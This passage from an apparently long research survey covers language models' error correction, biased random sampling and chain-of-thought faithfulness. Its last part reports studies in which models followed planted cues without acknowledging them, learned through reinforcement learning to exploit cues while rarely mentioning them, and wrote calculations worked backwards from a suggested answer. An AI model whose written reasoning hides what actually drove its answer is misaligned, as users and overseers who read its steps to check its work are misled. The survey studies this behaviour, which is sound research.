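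Tsui attributes the gap to training data. Words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", are almost absent from ordinary collections of example answers but common in text written by reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the gap by 76%.

These results come from errors that researchers inserted, which may be easier to recognise than a model's own. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so correcting most natural mistakes takes more than a reminder to look again. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on inserted errors did not teach models to correct their own, even on small multiplication and Sudoku problems.

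Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested separately whether models notice a mistake and whether they respond to doubt. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters stated their confidence after every step of a mathematics problem. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Theron then replaced the stated figure with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. The 10% figure increased the share of runs that reached the right answer by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points.

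But inserting the same doubt after correct steps reduced the share of right answers by up to 22.8 percentage points. In the two-state model, doubt raises both the error rate and the repair rate, so it helps only if it appears mostly after mistakes.

The models in these two studies are small or old, but current agents also repair more when told that something is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta sent agents only the message "verification failed" after a failed request. With this message, the agents repaired between 28% and 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with between 8% and 30% without it.

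### Finding the cause and undoing its effects

Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options at each step, and only one sequence is right. A model that chose at random would need about a million attempts on average. If it could identify the earliest wrong step after each failure and avoid that choice from then on, it would need at most 21.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove a general version of this result. If a model can find the earliest wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows as a power of the solution's length instead of exponentially. If it only finds errors in the second half of an n-step solution, it is no more likely to choose the right first step after 2^(n/2) attempts. The theorem assumes that the model reflects only on failed attempts and stops when it succeeds, so the model must already be able to tell whether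 something has gone wrong, which is the ability Theron found lacking.

An agent that notices a problem may still fail to undo its effects. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, a 2026 study, tested whether six agents that operate ordinary computer programs could continue from situations their own mistakes had created. The best agent recovered completely in 25.5% of cases within three attempts. No agent recognised the error in more than 44% of runs, and most runs in which an agent did recognise it still failed. Agents often identified the problem but left it alone or repaired only some of its consequences.

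*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software tasks, agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In computer-use tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. These results may differ from Theron's because Theron placed the doubt exactly where the error was, before anything else depended on it, while an agent may notice a mistake much later. Agents may also be more likely to notice serious mistakes, which are harder to repair, so comparing noticed and unnoticed mistakes can't show the effect of noticing alone.

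### Corrections by reasoning models

Some reasoning models are good at correcting errors that researchers insert. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an arithmetic error into the reasoning of four open models. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of school-level problems and 81.9% of harder ones. Three smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 6% of the school-level problems. Yet in 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong result, but they still gave the right answer.

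Recovery was much rarer without inserted errors. Phan and colleagues report it in at most 1.9% of all responses, but most of those responses contained no mistake to recover from. When the reasoning on school-level problems ended with a wrong result, the models still gave the right answer in about 5% to 11% of cases.

How much an inserted error matters also depends on the problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed a number in one step of a correct solution and had the model Gemma-2-9B continue from there. The change led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of school mathematics problems but 64.5% of multi-step arithmetic problems. On the school problems, the model usually continued as if the number had not been changed. Success on such problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can restore a correct intermediate result when its later steps depend on it. A small reasoning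 model carried fewer of the errors through to its answers.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. The models spent 17% to 48% of their tokens on further checking. Over 90% of these checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking raised final accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Corrected answers were also rare in the arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues.

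These figures show that models seldom repair a mistake after they have reached an answer. The figures leave out mistakes that a model corrects before answering, since those attempts would count as successful first tries. The repair rate for individual steps could therefore be much higher.

### Long chains and good recovery

The two-state model has separate parameters for making errors and repairing them, and a language model can be good at avoiding errors without being equally good at repairing them, or the reverse. Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a study for the information systems conference PACIS. Ten language models extended and reorganised a Python program over a chain of tasks. Automatic tests checked each step, and a model that failed had one chance to correct its work.

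The depth a model reached was only partly correlated with how often it recovered. GPT-5 did best on both measures, but some smaller models recovered well despite reaching only moderate depths. Because a failed test alerted the model to each error, the recovery rate here measures how well models locate and repair mistakes, not whether they notice them.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct on their own. GPT-5's result doesn't support this hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it because the tests gave the model outside help.

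### Choosing the operation and updating the state

Preventing an error requires knowing which part of a step goes wrong. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studies this in CWM, a "code world model" from Meta. Developers train such a model on records of program runs to write each line as it executes, followed by the resulting values of the variables.

The test program assigns whole numbers to five variables and then rearranges the values 8 to 128 times. A typical line is "a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d", which gives a the old value of c, b the old value of e, and so on. All the lines are in the prompt. At each step, CWM has to write the next line and then the new values.

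Errors do a lot of damage in this task because each line only moves the existing values around. If two values are in the wrong places, later correct updates will move them without fixing the error.

When CWM wrote both the program lines and the values, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Rahmani then supplied the correct line at every step and left CWM to write only the values. It was still right 90% of the time after 128 steps, or about 99.92% accurate per update if the rate is constant. Most failures therefore came from writing the wrong operation, even though CWM only had to copy the next line of the program. In one example, CWM wrote "c, a, b" where the program had "b, a, c", then correctly carried out the line it had written.

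Updating the state isn't always easy, however. In another test, Rahmani combined several functions that change text, using only those that CWM performed correctly at least 90% of the time on their own. CWM averaged 95.3% on these individual functions, so it would complete five in a row correctly 79% of the time if errors were independent. It did so 25% of the time. It made no errors on combinations of five functions for numbers, lists and other types of data. Rahmani attributes the difference to tokens, because a small change to text can divide it into completely different tokens.

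### How training changes the error and repair rates

Training on correct execution traces lowers the error rate by making the correct next line more probable when the earlier lines are right. But as in behaviour cloning, it doesn't directly train the model to repair mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the model's own runs can raise the repair rate as well, if the model is rewarded for runs in which it corrects its mistakes.

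Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, used both methods. They recorded the execution of about 30 million Python functions and had another model rewrite the records as ordinary explanations. After training on these explanations, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 37.5% to 68.0% accuracy at predicting the output of short programs, and one with 7 billion improved from 48.5% to 75.5%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions on harder programs. CWM's accuracy on programs it had written itself rose from 57.7% to 80.2%. These figures measure correct outputs, so they don't show how many runs were free of errors.

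The team also let the trained CWM use its predictions to repair its solutions to programming problems. It predicted what its program would print for a few sample inputs, compared this with the known correct outputs, and submitted the program or rewrote it. The share of correct solutions rose from 57.8% to 63.2%. CWM repaired about 25% of the programs that were wrong at first and broke about 9% of those that were right. If those rates stayed the same each time it repeated the process, accuracy would level off at about 74%. In practice, accuracy would probably level off below that, because the programs that remain wrong tend to be the hardest to fix.

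A version of CWM whose reinforcement learning covered only problem solving got 60.8% right without repairs. Repair therefore made up for weaker first attempts and added about 2 points. Training mattered more than the chance to repair. When Maimon and colleagues gave the same repair process to the original CWM and Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell by 4.8 and 10.6 points, respectively. The models often mispredicted the output and ignored the results of the comparison.

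Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two models on worked solutions with different amounts of checking. Training on solutions that continued to the sixth answer, rather than stopping at the first, improved the accuracy of the models' first answers by 3.75 percentage points. The models' later corrections added only 0.3 points, even though the longer solutions contained much more checking.

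## Procedures that themselves call for random choices

Some procedures include steps with no single right result. A medical trial assigns patients to groups by chance, and many simulations accept a proposed change with some probability. If a step requires flipping a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, heads and tails are both legitimate results, so a single output can't show whether the model followed the instruction. The model carries out the step correctly only if it produces heads with a probability of 30%. An observer can check this by repeating the step many times or by reading the model's probabilities directly.

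### Greedy decoding and a biased coin

Suppose a model gives heads exactly the right probability, 0.3. How often it produces heads still depends on how the computer chooses the output:

| Way of choosing | Share of heads |
|---|---|
| One draw at temperature 1 | 30% |
| One draw at temperature 0.5 | 15.5% |
| Majority of 11 draws at temperature 1 | 7.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% |

Low temperatures and voting remove random slips from tasks with one correct answer, but they distort a correct distribution when the procedure calls for random choices. Greedy decoding can't make such choices at all, because it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, apart from rounding effects that can't be set to a required probability such as 30%.

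A language model can make a random choice with set odds if the prompt supplies the randomness. For example, a program draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the model answers "heads" if u is below 0.3, so the model only has to compare two numbers. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Qwen3 models in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. When models with 4 billion or more parameters used a supplied random number to choose among ten digits, a statistical test found no bias. Drawing from a bell curve required a model with 8 billion parameters. Models could also work through the code of a random-number generator step by step if the prompt supplied a starting value, or seed. When they had to choose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds and the bias returned.

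### Stated and sampled distributions

Researchers usually measure the error as *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and required probabilities of each outcome. For a coin, this is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of heads.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 separate requests. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200. The model had evidently read the instruction, but it treated the more probable outcome as the correct answer. Other models had similar trouble. The table shows the distance from the target over 200 requests:

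| Model | Fair coin | 70/30 choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.055 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.140 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.455 | 0.300 |

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on the fair-coin task, and 0.3 on the other task if it always picks the more likely option. Gemini's score of 0.055 on the fair-coin task is small enough to be due to chance.

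When GPT-4o instead had to write out the probabilities, or a list of 20 outcomes in the right proportions, its average distance over five targets was 0.03. Eight different prompts for single draws gave averages between 0.43 and 0.52. The low figure is less impressive because the prompt already contained the probabilities and the model only had to repeat them. Jang and colleagues have better evidence from 100 opinion-survey questions whose results the prompt did not supply. When GPT-4o estimated the survey results directly, its average distance from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated respondents.

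In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. The test is strict enough that, over 1,000 flips of a coin meant to land heads 70% of the time, a model would fail if it produced heads more than about 74% of the time. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of the size of the bias.

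However, the bias can be large enough to matter. Gu and colleagues told models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. In 1,024 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this could attack D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose each server equally often at random.

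### Why a correct description doesn't help

A model can correctly write the probabilities "A: 0.7, B: 0.3" without being able to sample from them, because the number it writes and the probability with which it writes a word are separate outputs of the network. Writing the probabilities has one right answer, so the correct tokens should be the most probable ones, whereas sampling correctly requires the model to give the token "A" itself a probability of 0.7.

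For the choice that should have been 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o made A about 2.5 million times as probable as B. Jang and colleagues calculate that producing the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. A temperature chosen for one target split would also be wrong for another.

They also had GPT-4o write out a standard sampling procedure: list the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and choose the outcome whose range contains u. For the 70/30 choice, the model did every step correctly except drawing u. Its values of u all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A instead of choosing it about 70% of the time. On a harder target with five outcomes, the model's answer matched its own u only 20% of the time, so the non-random steps can fail too.

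Asking for many draws in one reply improves the proportions, but the draws are not independent. GPT-4o's lists of 20 had almost the same order each time, and for a fair coin they tended to alternate between heads and tails. The model was writing a list with the right totals rather than making 20 separate draws. When the list had only one entry, the full bias returned.

### Base models and instruction training

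A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on instructions and preferred answers. Several studies have found that this extra training makes its random choices worse.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) provides the most precise comparison, calculating the probability that open models give to every whole number in a range instead of estimating it from samples. All 15 pairs of base and instruction-trained models became less uniform after the extra training. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance between the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3's distribution and a uniform one rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum, and the trained model chose 17 practically every time. The favourite number varied between trained models, and the base model's favourite did not predict the trained model's. A common setting that discards unlikely tokens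 changed the distributions by a median of only 0.035, so most of the bias was in the models' own probabilities.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had found the same tendency in 1,500 draws from each of several versions of Llama 3.1. The instruction-trained versions strongly preferred 7. They also did worse than the base models at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that had access to their probabilities. Per 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, while Meta's own instruction-trained version lost 50 more than it won.

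Jang and colleagues tested how closely models' choices matched stated distributions, including unequal ones. The average distance from the target was about 0.2 for three base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for their instruction-trained versions. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose distance on the 70/30 choice fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after instruction training. The base models also failed on both unequal targets with five outcomes, so instruction training amplifies an existing weakness.

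These comparisons used different prompts for the two kinds of model, which could explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of the parameter change from instruction training they applied. For Qwen2.5, the average distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%. This is good evidence that the training causes the bias, at least in models with about 7 billion parameters.

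A likely reason is that developers reward each response separately. If one answer earns even slightly more than the others, the model does best by always giving it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, instead rewarded a small Qwen model according to how often a group of 64 responses contained each outcome. A response with outcome x earned

2 × (required probability of x − share of the other responses with x)

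If heads should have probability 0.3 and half of the other responses are heads, a "heads" response gets a reward of −0.4 and a "tails" response gets +0.4. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678 before this training and 0.041 afterwards, still about eight times too high. On kinds of distribution that were not in the training data, the median error beyond what chance would produce fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each target reduced it only to 0.478.

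### Rejection sampling in words

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tried to correct the bias without training, using a classical algorithm called rejection sampling. It turns draws from an easy distribution Q into draws from a target distribution P. For a target with 30% heads, using a fair coin as Q, it works like this:

1. Flip the fair coin to get a proposal x.
2. Find M, the largest ratio of P(x) to Q(x). The ratios are 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for heads and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for tails, so M is 1.4.
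3. Accept the proposal with probability A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x)). This is 1 for tails and 0.3/0.7, or about 0.429, for heads.
4. If the proposal is rejected, discard it and start again.

Out of 1,000 flips, about 500 are tails, which the algorithm always accepts. Of the 500 heads, it accepts about 214. Heads therefore make up 214/714, or 30%, of the accepted results. Each accepted result takes M = 1.4 flips on average.

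In *verbalised rejection sampling*, the model makes the decision in step 3. The prompt tells it that it is a rejection sampler, describes the target and the fair coin in words, and gives the proposed value. The model writes an explanation and then T to accept or F to reject. An ordinary program supplies the proposals, sends a new request for each one, and keeps the accepted values.

The fair coin flips come from outside the model, while the randomness in the acceptance decision has to come from sampling the model's text. A program that can flip a fair coin could just as easily flip a biased one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and present the method as a way to study and improve what models can do without tools.

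### An error in the acceptance step

The acceptance decision is itself a biased coin flip, which models do badly. To see why the method can still help, suppose the model always accepts tails but accepts heads with some probability a, which may be wrong. The final share of heads is then a / (1 + a):

| Probability of accepting heads | Final share of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 (always reject) | 0% |
| 0.329 | 24.7% |
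| 0.429 (correct) | 30.0% |
| 0.529 | 34.6% |
| 0.6 (M left out) | 37.5% |
| 1 (always accept) | 50% |

An error of 0.1 in the acceptance probability changes the final share by only about 0.05. If a is the acceptance probability used and a* is the correct one, the final error equals the acceptance error divided by (1 + a)(1 + a*), so it can't be larger than the acceptance error. The reduction is greatest for targets near 50% and almost disappears for very rare outcomes.

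The first and last rows also show what happens under greedy decoding. If the model always makes the same decision about heads, the result is either no heads or 50% heads, even though the proposals are random. A published transcript from Llama 3.1 70B shows how this can happen in ordinary sampling too. The target was 75% ones, and the proposal was a zero. The model correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third, wrote that it had no random-number generator, and rejected the zero because one third is less than one half. It also wrote that this was an incorrect use of the method. If it always reasoned this way, every accepted value would be a one.

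### How much of the gain comes from the algorithm

Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 draws for each and four ways of wording the target. They report the sum of the errors over all the targets. Dividing by 101 gives the average error:

| Model | Asked directly | Verbalised rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.196 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.208 | 0.109 |
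| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.201 | 0.054 |

With only 100 draws per target, even a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.03, so three of the models came fairly close. Rewording the direct request helped less reliably. Llama's error fell by half in the best case when the prompt stated both probabilities instead of one, but the best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

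The prompt might have caused the improvement by making the models reason differently. To test this, Xiao and colleagues always proposed a one and adjusted the target so that the correct acceptance probability equalled the probability they wanted. This removed the outside coin flips, so the result depended only on the model's decision. Llama's average error was 0.117 in this test, so the prompt alone accounted for more than half of the improvement from 0.196 to 0.060.

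But that benefit seems to have been partly accidental, because Llama often left M out of the formula in its explanations. When the prompt told it to calculate M correctly, the error without outside coin flips rose to 0.183, barely better than asking directly, while the complete method still had an error of only 0.073. With the right formula, nearly all the improvement came from the algorithm. GPT-4.1 nano's results also suggest this. Its acceptance decisions alone had an average error of 0.264, worse than its direct coin flips, but the complete method's error was about half that of the direct flips.

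## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Comparing each line of a trace with the procedure shows whether the model executed the procedure faithfully, but not whether it used those lines to reach its answer. The degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer is called *chain-of-thought faithfulness*. A run can have either property without the other.

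A model can write all seven moves of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly even if it recalled the final position from memory. It has then executed the procedure faithfully, but the written moves don't reflect how it got its answer. Another model might make the wrong third move described earlier, work out each later position from the line before, and report that the disks are split between two pegs. This run breaks the procedure, but a reader can trace the wrong answer to the third move.

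Whether the written steps produce the answer matters most when the answer is separate from the steps. If a user wants only a list of moves, it doesn't matter how the model produced the list, as long as it is correct. But if the user wants a total or a decision and reads the steps to check it, steps that played no part in producing it are poor evidence for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. They estimated that in 217 of them, the main method or a safety claim depended on the written steps reflecting the model's computation.

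### Four criteria

Barez and colleagues consider written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes the important causes of the answer, even if it omits some internal calculations. They divide faithfulness into four criteria, which a simple problem can illustrate. A model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It calculates the third side as √(25 + 144) = 13 and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm.

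| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the conclusion | Someone changes 13 to 16 in the text, and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion results from the written reasoning | The prompt contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model answers 32 because of it |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause of the answer | The model recalls the answer to a familiar problem, but the text contains only a calculation |
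| Soundness | The reasoning follows accepted rules, such as those of arithmetic | The model writes that √169 is 16 |

Barez and colleagues write that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model's actual reasoning may be incorrect, but they then treat all four criteria as necessary. For procedures, it is clearer to keep soundness separate from the other three. The Hanoi run with the wrong third move isn't sound, but someone looking for the mistake can rely on its text.

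Some failures are visible in the text. In one example, a model calculated the third side of a triangle as 16 and later added "the hypotenuse length of 13" without mentioning the change. A shortcut that the text omits is harder to detect, because every written line may be correct and consistent with the others. Barez and colleagues hold that only examining the network's internal activity can reveal such a shortcut. Experiments that change the text can at least show that the model didn't need a particular step.

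### Changing the text

Lanham and colleagues carried out the best-known early experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their approach, which has three parts:

1. The model writes its reasoning and gives an answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off partway, insert a mistake, or reword it without changing its meaning.
3. The model answers again from the altered text, and the researchers compare the two answers.

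If the answer stays the same after the written steps are cut short, the model didn't need the missing part. If it stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the mistaken step didn't determine it. If it changes when the steps are reworded but keep their meaning, the wording itself affected it.

Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the written reasoning on the answer varied greatly between tasks. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026), a philosophical paper that surveys this research, they also found that reasoning seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models. Šekrst's explanation is that a weak model may have to rely on the text it has written, while a stronger one can often solve the problem internally and write a plausible explanation afterwards.

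When researchers insert a mistake into a model's written steps, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may have produced the answer without using the steps, or it may have corrected the mistake, in which case it did use them. And if the researchers ask for the answer in a new turn, the model can solve the problem again from the original question.

As Šekrst describes their method, Tutek and colleagues remove the information in one reasoning step from the model's parameters and measure how its prediction changes. This avoids giving the model text it wouldn't have written. They found that some steps affected the answer and others didn't.

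### Cues that the text leaves out

Researchers can also add a cue to the question and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and they wrote detailed justifications that never mentioned it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues.

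Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models this way in 2025, using six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit the cues, but the models mentioned the cues in fewer than 2% of cases. This fits how such training works, because rewarding only the answer does not encourage a model to report where the answer came from.

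Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a cue, then six more times, each with a different cue pointing to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the cue as influential and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The experiment took 41,832 runs at temperature zero, and the five cues that added text changed the answer in 10,276 of them.

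Two automated methods then judged the same reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the text showed that the answer depended on the cue. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement:

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
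| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The measured rate of acknowledgement can depend heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. With the professor cue, for example, a model may write that a professor favours option C and then argue for C on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the cue may not. On the same texts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the phrase search gave an overall rate of 98.9% and the judge gave 68.3%.

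By Sonnet's judgement, the rate also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relationship with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that this is because the new cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition and the model may have been updated. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one experiment, but not results between experiments.

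A model that switches to the suggested option without acknowledging the suggestion may not have omitted anything, since it might have switched for an unrelated reason. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that cue tests can overstate how unfaithful models are.

Young also ran a keyword search for mentions of the cue, which found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but replies to multiple-choice questions are usually short and may omit the cue simply because they omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the reply will usually not learn that the cue played a part.

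### Cues in a long calculation

When a model leaves out a cue that changed its answer, its text is incomplete, but the other written steps may still have had an effect. Suppose a model adds forty numbers in writing, and the prompt mentions that a colleague got 1,912. If the model replaces its own total with 1,912 and doesn't mention the colleague, the text misrepresents where the last line came from. The model may still have calculated each earlier subtotal from the one before it. To find out, a researcher would have to change one subtotal and see whether the next line changes too.

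Cue tests also give the model an unusually easy shortcut, because the cue is a single letter that supplies the entire answer. Most long procedures have no such shortcut. In the running-total task, for example, nothing in the prompt reveals the next total.

A known or suggested result can affect the intermediate steps of a calculation. Barez and colleagues describe a case from a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt gave the model a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, in which a cosine was 0.8 and the result was 4. The researchers found that it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer.

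The Tower of Hanoi provides a cue of this kind because the disks' final position is well known. In the failed run from *BeyondBench* described earlier, Qwen3-4B stopped after about half the necessary moves and wrote that all seven disks had reached the goal. It probably based that claim on the expected ending rather than on the moves it had listed.

### Changing a step and continuing from there

Jia and Mu measured directly whether written steps affect later ones. Their method prevents the model from simply starting again in a new turn:

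1. Choose a problem that the model has solved correctly in at least three written steps.
2. Change one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through.
3. Delete everything after the changed step and have the model continue from there.
4. Check whether the final answer is now wrong.

Besides the changed numbers described earlier, Jia and Mu tested false statements in words, such as a confident claim that some wrong answer is correct. The table shows how often each kind of change led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer:

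| Change | School mathematics | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A different number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| A false statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Researchers conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer when a problem is easy for the model, but that the model relies on it when the problem is hard. In a statistical analysis of 28,584 continuations, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and the type of change for only 0.8%.

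That figure probably overstates the role of difficulty. Jia and Mu ranked the tasks by difficulty themselves and made multi-step arithmetic the only task in the top category, so the figure also counts anything else unusual about arithmetic as difficulty. Within multi-step arithmetic, the type of change made a difference of 46 percentage points. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in only 18.9% of logic problems and 16.2% of counting problems from the same collection of hard tasks.

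These results all fit a simpler explanation, which is that a written number matters when a later step needs it and the model can't easily get it from somewhere else. In a school problem, the original quantities are still in the question, and the model can often recalculate the intermediate result in a single pass. In a longer chain of arithmetic, the text may be the only usable source of a subtotal. A false remark in words does less harm because no later calculation uses it. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number led to about as many wrong answers as doubling it and adding 3.

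The effect of the change's position also fits this explanation, because an early result has more later steps that might use it. Across all the tasks, a change early in the text led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for a late one.

Other models gave similar but not identical results. Changing numbers led Llama-3.1-8B to wrong answers in about 12% of school problems and 78% of multi-step arithmetic problems. Across all the hard tasks, changes led to wrong answers in 16.8% of continuations by a small DeepSeek reasoning model, 40.9% by Gemma and 65.5% by Llama.

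The reasoning model may have read the changed steps and corrected them, so this result doesn't mean that it made less use of its text. The experiment doesn't reliably measure how often such corrections happened. When Jia and Mu gave an AI judge four different sets of instructions for classifying Gemma's correct answers, the share classified as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%. Only the share of wrong answers didn't depend on these instructions.

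A model that ignores a changed step may still have used the rest of the text, because the experiment changes one step at a time, leaves the earlier steps intact, and lets the model write new ones afterwards. The experiment also tests only whether the text affects the answer. A model could depend on its written numbers and still calculate each one by a method the text doesn't describe.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

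Lindsey and colleagues found an example of that second kind of mismatch when they mapped which patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced which others as it calculated 36 + 59.

The schoolbook method for 36 + 59 adds the ones first (6 + 9 = 15), writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Haiku instead used two parallel paths through the network. One estimated the size of the sum, using patterns that respond to adding "something near 36 to something near 60". The other worked out only the last digit, using the learned fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The network then combined the two results. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

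When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying. That is a correct way to add, but the model had used a different one. Barez and colleagues classify the explanation as a failure of completeness because it leaves out the shortcut.

This is good evidence that a model's account of its method can come from textbook descriptions rather than from access to its own workings. It supports part of Zhang's argument, that models learn to explain and to execute procedures separately, but gives less support to the conclusion that they can't execute procedures reliably, since Haiku's own method gave the correct sum.

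The example is also weaker evidence about chain-of-thought than it may seem, because Haiku gave its answer immediately and explained it afterwards, so the answer could not have depended on written reasoning. If Haiku had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" first, the carried 1 might well have influenced the next digit. Changing that 1 to a 2 and letting the model continue would test this. Tracing a network's internal computations reveals more than such a test, but Jia and Mu point out that it is laborious and has so far covered only individual examples.

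### Correct answers from procedures that nobody ran

If a researcher tells a model to add two numbers by carrying and checks only the sums, a model using Haiku's method would get full marks. The score would look like evidence that the model can carry out the schoolbook procedure, even though it used a different method. Similarly, a researcher couldn't tell from the results alone that the agents that agreed to open fifty files individually had processed them with one command.

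Let f be the share of runs in which the model really carries out the procedure and gets its answer that way. In the other runs, some shortcut gives the right answer with probability s. The measured accuracy is then

A = f + (1 − f) × s

If f is 60% and s is 80%, accuracy is 92%. Someone who knows only this figure can't rule out any value of f from zero to 92%. If the shortcut can be measured separately, for instance by having the model answer without writing anything, the formula can be turned round:

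f = (A − s) / (1 − s)

With A = 92% and s = 80%, this gives 60% again. The calculation assumes that the shortcut works as often in these runs as when the model has to answer immediately, so it gives a rough estimate at best.

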